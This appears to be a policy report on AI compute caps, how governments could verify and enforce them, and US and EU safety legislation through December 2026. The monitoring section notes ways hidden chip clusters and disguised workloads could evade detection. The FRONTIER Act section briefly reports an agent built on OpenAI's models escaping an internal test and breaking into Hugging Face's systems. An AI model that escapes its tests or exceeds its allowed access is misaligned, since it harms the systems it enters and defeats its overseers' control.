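To find chips already sold, governments would have to combine sales records, electricity data, satellite images and tips from employees. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

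A cluster of 16 H100s is a minor threat by itself because it would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days. The draft is therefore weakest against hidden sites with a few hundred to a few thousand chips, which are large enough to exceed the cap quickly and possibly small enough to escape notice.

Under Miotti's treaty, countries would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate the rules for outside inspectors later.

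### Checking what the chips are doing

Most registered chips would be running existing models for customers, which Scher and colleagues would allow. Inspectors would have to distinguish this from training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so a data centre with slower cables could answer users' questions but not train a large model. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

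For a training run above 10^22 operations, a developer would have to give officials its code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Officials could examine the model during training and pause the run if they found worrying capabilities.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 methods of monitoring chips, verifying claims about them and enforcing limits. The most important ones for a cap are at very different stages:

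| Method | Stage in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now | Takes many staff and isn't continuous |
| Measuring electricity use | Usable now for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Classifying workloads from power and network data | Usable now if the cloud provider cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
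| Keeping a register of chips | Near-term | Secure ways to identify each chip need more research |
| Locating chips by timing their signals | Near-term | An adversary might build equipment to deceive it |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Proving cryptographically how a model was trained | Needs research and development | The methods are at an early stage |
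| Building off-switches into chips | Needs research and development | Designing and distributing new chips takes years |
| Limiting which chips can connect at high speed | Speculative if built into the chip | Newer training methods need less communication |
| Requiring several governments to unlock a training run | Speculative | No prototype |

The classifiers in the third row identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only when nobody was trying to fool them. Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips that can do this, and that enough of them would take another four years to reach data centres. A government that started in 2026 would therefore have to wait until about 2032 at the earliest to use this method.

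Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Governments may also run out of time, because they can impose such controls only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

Supporters of a cap reply that they don't have to wait for better hardware. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors inside the data centres and develop the hardware during the halt. They think engineers could add monitoring equipment to existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. *The Scramble* similarly argues that most work on elaborate hardware and cryptographic proofs can follow a first phase of restraint, when governments would spend far more on it. This is a good answer for declared data centres, since inspectors already do comparable work in nuclear plants. It is less useful for hidden ones, because a meter in a new chip doesn't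 help inspectors find an old chip in a warehouse.

### Other countries and sanctions

A cap in one country mostly gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the American frontier in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the cap elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

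They would therefore let countries that join the coalition buy AI chips and use them under supervision, and would normally refuse other countries both chips and the equipment to make them. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Ansari cites an assessment that these controls have mostly succeeded, although some traders evade them by re-exporting chips through third countries.

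ControlAI proposes an agreement that takes effect only when enough countries have joined, so that no government has to stop first and hope that others follow. Leahy and Alfour call an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament" because the United States would be stopping first. A conditional agreement removes the risk of stopping alone, but it also gives every government a reason to wait for the others to join.

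According to Scher and colleagues, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough by mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest working toward one in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and trust. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about domestic restraint and even more pessimistic about international restraint. But it also argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that dependence on a single supply chain for chips gives governments real leverage.

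Sanctions are another difficulty. Under Miotti's treaty, countries would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, then try other ways of disrupting the project. They would presume that anyone who trained above the cap without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent. They also want chips concentrated in fewer places, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary.

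Leahy and Alfour also claim a right of self-defence against any country that pursues superintelligence. The threat of attack works only if governments believe it. A nuclear-armed country might doubt that anyone would attack its data centres, and an attack could start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose that governments set a cap of 10^24 operations and never change it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, developers can build a more capable model each year without breaking the law. They can match what 10^25 operations achieve today once the requirement has fallen tenfold:

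3^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 operations will permit what 10^25 operations achieve today after about 2.1 years, and what 10^26 achieve today after 4.2 years. After about 5.7 years, it will permit the equivalent of a run of 5 × 10^26, the size of Grok 4. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is within the range of recent estimates, these three points will arrive after one year, two years and 2.7 years.

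Governments could keep lowering the cap, but enforcement would get harder each time. The next table shows the cap they would need to hold developers to what 10^24 operations achieve today, and how long an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take to reach it. The times assume the chips run in a fast 8-bit format at 50% utilisation.

| Years from now | Cap needed | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
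|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

To keep that time at two years, governments would also have to lower the limit on unregistered chips, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor people's computers and think it would be wrong to try. A commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10^20 operations might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many in little more than a day, so the commenter wanted a plan that would never depend on enforcing such a limit.

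Governments would also have to agree on each reduction. Miotti's treaty provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year, and later for an international agency that would adjust the thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

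### Restricting research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues would avoid most of these reductions by banning the research that makes them necessary. They consider this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because a limit on compute alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms. They worry more about sudden advances than steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning.

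Their restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. People could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Developers with permission to train models using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could use only techniques on an approved list, which would keep new discoveries out of legal models. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

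Governments would enforce the ban by monitoring researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Officials would probably notice a large secret project, but they might miss a few researchers using ordinary computers.

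The ban would also face legal challenges. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. Secrecy would be harder to defend for AI research because much of it is already public and most of its uses are civilian.

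### Costs, surveillance and concentrated power

A halt would deprive people of whatever benefits more capable general-purpose models might bring, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a record of several years of solving problems in controlling AI, and they would let governments make exceptions to the cap for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. These exceptions would preserve many specialised tools, but they would be less useful to a scientist who wanted a better general-purpose assistant, because the agreement is meant to prevent that kind of model.

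The agreement would also give governments a great deal of power. They would know the location of every large group of AI chips, inspect private training runs and keep track of individual researchers. The United States and China could veto changes to the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse this system, but argue that racing ahead is worse because control over a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people in a private company. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. Otherwise, governments would be accepting the definite drawbacks of surveillance to guard against an uncertain danger. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and multilateral control, but don't work them out in detail.

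### Models that already exist

A training cap shares a weakness of the existing thresholds, because it does not limit the compute used to run a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that companies are turning to this kind of compute for better results. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second would apply to it directly, but that is the peak speed of about 100,000 AI chips, so the limit would restrict only very large deployments.

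Research done by AI models is harder to restrict. If existing models can design better algorithms, they can reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system without anyone breaking the cap. Interviews and employment records would not reveal this work, because models would be doing it. Inspectors would have to examine what the models in each data centre were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider far more invasive than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

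In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially in this way. Months later, MIRI reported anecdotal evidence that models were significantly speeding up development inside AI companies, and the companies have since given them more of that work. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before models can automate much of AI research. After that point, they write, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

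## What have campaigners won and lost in legislatures?

No legislature has adopted a cap on training compute. Campaigners have won safety duties in the EU and disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. They lost every provision that would have let an American state keep a dangerous model off the market or fine its developer heavily for the harm it caused. In Congress they helped stop a ban on state AI laws, but by December 2026 they had not won a federal safety law.

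### The EU's compromise

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI systems by use, so it mostly didn't cover models with no particular purpose. The Future of Life Institute and other groups campaigned to have these general-purpose models included. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that used such models for risky purposes. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine later obtained, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

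ChatGPT made it hard to leave general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put safety duties on the developers of all "foundation models", regardless of training compute. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral.

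Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023 by limiting the safety duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold let Parliament keep binding safety rules while sparing almost every European developer, at least at first. Industry tried again in July 2025, when more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, but the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule a month later.

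### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security California sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to propose it and campaigned for it.

The first version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance test would have accounted for algorithmic progress, because a developer who reached the same capability with less compute would still have had to comply. Start-ups objected that it would eventually cover ordinary models. Wiener dropped it and narrowed the bill further by requiring that a model also cost more than $100 million to train.

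The version that passed was still much stronger than any state law since. A developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training and take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack
- keep the ability to shut down every copy of the model under its control
- hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
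- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million line, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

Wiener had already weakened the bill on 15 August, largely in response to a letter from Anthropic. He removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the penalty of perjury for false safety statements. He also replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with one for "reasonable care", and cut most of the attorney general's proposed power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed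 its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters.

The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and legislators let the deadline pass.

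Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. These are real weaknesses of a compute threshold, but they are weak evidence of why he vetoed the bill, because a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

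### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and he then rewrote it around those recommendations.

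SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold, written safety plan, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also extended the deadline for reporting most incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. That summer the bill still required annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September. They also limited the detailed disclosure requirements to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

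The change in liability was as large as any of these. SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a developer had been careful enough, while SB 53 lets it judge only whether the developer met its disclosure duties and followed its own plan.

### New York rewrites a bill that had already passed

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, included a ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations.

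The June version covered models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, and also any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A company that spent $6 million on distilling a frontier model would have been covered. The final law does not cover that company, because at 2024 prices $6 million buys less than a tenth of 10^26 operations.

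Technology companies lobbied against the bill for the rest of the year. Governor Kathy Hochul could have blocked it by not signing it before January, and she first proposed replacing nearly all of the text with that of California's SB 53. The legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to use SB 53 as the base with some additions: the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a duty to describe safety measures "in detail", and a new supervisory office that developers pay for. They dropped the deployment ban and the coverage of distilled models, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

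Removing the $100 million compute-cost floor, by contrast, extended the law to developers that cross 10^26 operations for less than that, though the heaviest duties apply only if their revenue is high enough. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law after Hochul signed it in December.

### An audit duty in Illinois, and a defeat in Utah

Proposals to require outside audits failed twice in California, once with SB 1047 and once in the drafting of SB 53, before Illinois enacted such a requirement in SB 315. Illinois legislators passed the bill shortly before a federal bill appeared that would have displaced it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

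The Illinois audit is less demanding than the SB 1047 audit would have been. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable care, whereas Illinois auditors check only whether a developer follows its own protocols. The revenue condition and the 2028 start date probably made the duty easier to accept. Audits had also become less contentious. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, names third-party auditing as one of the measures that large developers and safety advocates both support.

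Even a modest bill could fail. Utah's HB 286 copied California's 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and added child-protection plans for large chatbots. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican in a Republican state, and the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia later unseated a senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

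### The attempt to displace state laws

The White House's objection in Utah was part of a wider campaign for preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. AI companies and their trade groups want one national standard instead of separate state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few of those laws concern frontier models. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but this estimate depends on its own assumptions.

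In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. AI safety campaigners don't deserve most of the credit, because forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, along with groups concerned about children, musicians and consumers.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to sue states over their AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that a president has no authority to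 eliminate state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois acted the following summer.

The order is not a statute, but it could still work by putting pressure on states. Colorado had a broad AI law, unrelated to compute thresholds, that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

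### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first serious attempt to combine preemption with safety rules, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created federal duties for frontier developers. It would also have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how companies build models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but states could still have regulated how people use them. Trahan's office confirmed that the suspension extended beyond laws on catastrophic risk to a California law on training-data summaries and parts of another on watermarks, according to Saxena.

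The proposal united groups with quite different aims against it. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, gathered more than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU and the Consumer Federation of America. They argued in a letter, reported in Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, that the few state laws already matched one another, so the conflicting patchwork industry feared did not exist. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state measures in court.

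AI safety groups were less united. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in a statement carried by ArcaMax. ARI also bought advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's bipartisanship. A group that cares mainly about catastrophic risk has more reason to accept preemption than a union or a children's charity, because the federal duties offered in return concern that risk.

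### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the bill, cited the breach in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

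The bill has three tiers, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A public safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly audit; registration |
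| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

The middle tier would cover some well-funded laboratories that the states' revenue condition leaves out. A laboratory that spends billions but has only $60 million in sales would be a large developer under this bill, though one with no sales would still escape the heavier duties.

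The bill goes further than the state laws in three other ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by writing a lax one. At the largest developers, the outside body would judge whether safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which state auditors do not do. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

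Each violation could be fined up to $1 million a day, so one that lasted a month could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule but could not lower them. As training methods improve, the bill would therefore miss more of the efficient models, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them. The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out using emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act for that purpose.

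In exchange for these duties, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules on children, privacy, consumer protection or the use of AI. The official summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. Trahan's office told Saxena that existing laws would be "federalized", although the word "new" might suggest that they would survive.

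The narrower clause won over many of the draft's critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft but praised the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The office also collected praise from other supporters in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. There, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he expected passage to be "a pretty heavy lift". Several of the supporters quoted had reservations. Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, called the bill a step in the right direction with "important issues" left. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, did not want state laws to lapse until the federal replacements were ready. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180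 days to write the main rules, so this gap could last at least half a year. ARI still asked for changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

### After the November elections

By mid-September no part of the package had reached the House floor. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined bill.

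On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. AI was a campaign issue, but exit pollsters asked about "AI and data centers" together, so the answers are weak evidence of voters' views on catastrophic risk.

Trahan published a revised outline of the bill on 19 November. Its most important change is "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The new version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. As of early December, she had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may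 go ahead without him.

That would be a gamble. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to find at least four Republicans. Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, could veto the result, and the House majority is about 30 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him. A floor also gives industry much less of what it wants from a federal law, because a company would still have to follow a stricter law in Illinois. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not". But Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, has said he would reject a bill that sets a ceiling.

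Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), revives SB 1047's shutdown duty. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

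Two other proposals would control release directly. One, the American AI Security Act by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine a covered model before its release. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

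The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to what supporters of a compute cap want. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do instead of by compute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among its criteria the ability to accelerate AI research and the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The first could describe tools that AI companies already use, so the Act's reach would depend heavily on how many criteria a model had to meet.

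### What the concessions bought

| Bill | Trigger | Strongest duty | Maximum penalty | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 and $100 million | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk; be able to shut it down | 10% of training compute cost if harm resulted; 30% for repeats | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26; $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force |
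| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 and $100 million; distilled models above $5 million | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | $10 million; $30 million for repeats | Rewritten |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | As in SB 53 | Publish and follow a detailed framework | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | Starts January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | As in SB 53 | Publish safety and child-protection plans | Whistleblowers could also sue | Died in the Senate |
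| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Yearly outside audit | Higher for repeats | Signed; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10^26; three tiers | Obey an order to suspend a model | $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an order | In committee, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million; $500 million revenue from the system | Obey an order to shut down | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | In committee |

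Campaigners arguably got state laws passed by accepting weaker ones, though the concessions required were not fixed in advance and making them did not always work. Both bills that would have forbidden the release of an unreasonably risky model lost that provision when they reached a governor, and every law enacted since leaves the decision to the developer. Wiener gave up a regulator and most lawsuits before harm in August 2024, but the governor vetoed his bill in September. Fiefia started from the mildest text available and still lost, because the White House objected to states writing such rules at all. In New York, the governor set the terms after the legislature had already passed the strong version.

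A more hopeful reading is that modest laws become the base for stronger ones, and some later texts support it. Illinois adopted California's thresholds and added the audit that California had dropped. The FRONTIER Act closely follows the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in California's SB 53, and adds federal minimum standards and a power of suspension. New York is evidence against this reading, since Hochul used SB 53 as the model for weakening a stronger bill. For about a year, California's law hindered efforts in other states as much as it helped them.

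Events outside the legislatures probably did more than any state law to make stronger bills respectable. Peters and Khanna both opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later, Peters helped introduce the FRONTIER Act and Khanna co-sponsored the proposed ban on superintelligence. In between, models became much more capable, the Hugging Face breach occurred, and there was an election in which voters were worried about AI. Wiener won a seat in Congress that November. None of the stronger bills has become law, so the state laws have so far served as a base only for other state laws.

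Section 9 will largely determine whether they can go on doing so. Under the July wording, states could add no further rules on audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk, and only Congress could strengthen them. Under the November wording, Illinois could tighten its audits and other states could copy it. The outline does not specify who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" when, for example, it sets a shorter deadline for incident reports but a lower fine.

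## Do the agencies that must apply the rules have the technical capacity?

Only the EU's AI Office comes close to having the technical capacity it needs. It can demand documents and access to models, and a few dozen of its staff work on the safety of the most advanced ones, but it has too few people to test every model above 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois have given the work to emergency managers, lawyers and a financial regulator, and no staffing figures for it have been found. Government teams in Washington and London have more experience of testing models but no power to make a developer cooperate.

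### From a statute to an effect

Several things have to happen before a law like SB 53 or the AI Act changes what a developer does. A legislature or government has to fund the agency that applies the law. The agency has to hire people who understand how companies train and test models, and they have to write guidance on what developers should report. Developers then have to send the information, and somebody has to be able to check it. Finally, the agency needs a penalty that it is willing to use. Failure at one step can make the others useless, since even a large fine is unlikely to deter false reports if the agency can't detect them.

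President Biden's executive order set the first American compute threshold. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a rule for regular reports, in September 2024, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How US agencies carried out earlier AI mandates

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) measured how often this happens. They divided two executive orders from 2019 and 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 separate instructions, such as a requirement to publish a report by a certain date. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that the government had carried out each one. Where an instruction was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

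Agencies had verifiably carried out about 27% of the instructions and missed the deadline for another 16%. For the remaining 58%, the public record was inconclusive. Agencies did worst on the Act of Congress, meeting none of its four deadlines. One was for creating a federal job category for AI specialists, which the government would need in order to recruit them.

Lawrence and colleagues also tracked compliance with two duties across the whole government. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan describing their authority over AI. The White House budget office issued its guidance for these plans about 16 months late. Five of the 41 agencies that probably had to comply published a plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that allowed it to regulate AI.

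The 2020 order required agencies to publish a list of their own uses of AI. Of 220 agencies, 76% had not done so. Among the 125 with more than 400 employees, the figure was 62%. Some agencies may have had nothing to list, but even on the measure most favourable to them, 47% had published no list, and some of those demonstrably used machine learning. Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with orders so vague that agencies could not tell whether the orders applied to them.

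Two years later the record had improved. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025) looked at what 266 agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order and the budget office's instructions. Of the 35 largest, 86% had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. The figure for the 2019 plans was 12%, although that count also included smaller agencies.

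Agencies' funding and staffing for AI had not kept up with their paperwork. In their 2025 budget requests, 65% of agencies asked for no funds specifically for AI. Apart from the Department of Defense, which asked for $435 million, those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 to run the office of their chief AI officer, roughly the cost of one senior specialist. Of the chief AI officers agencies had named, 89% already had another senior job, and only one came from outside government.

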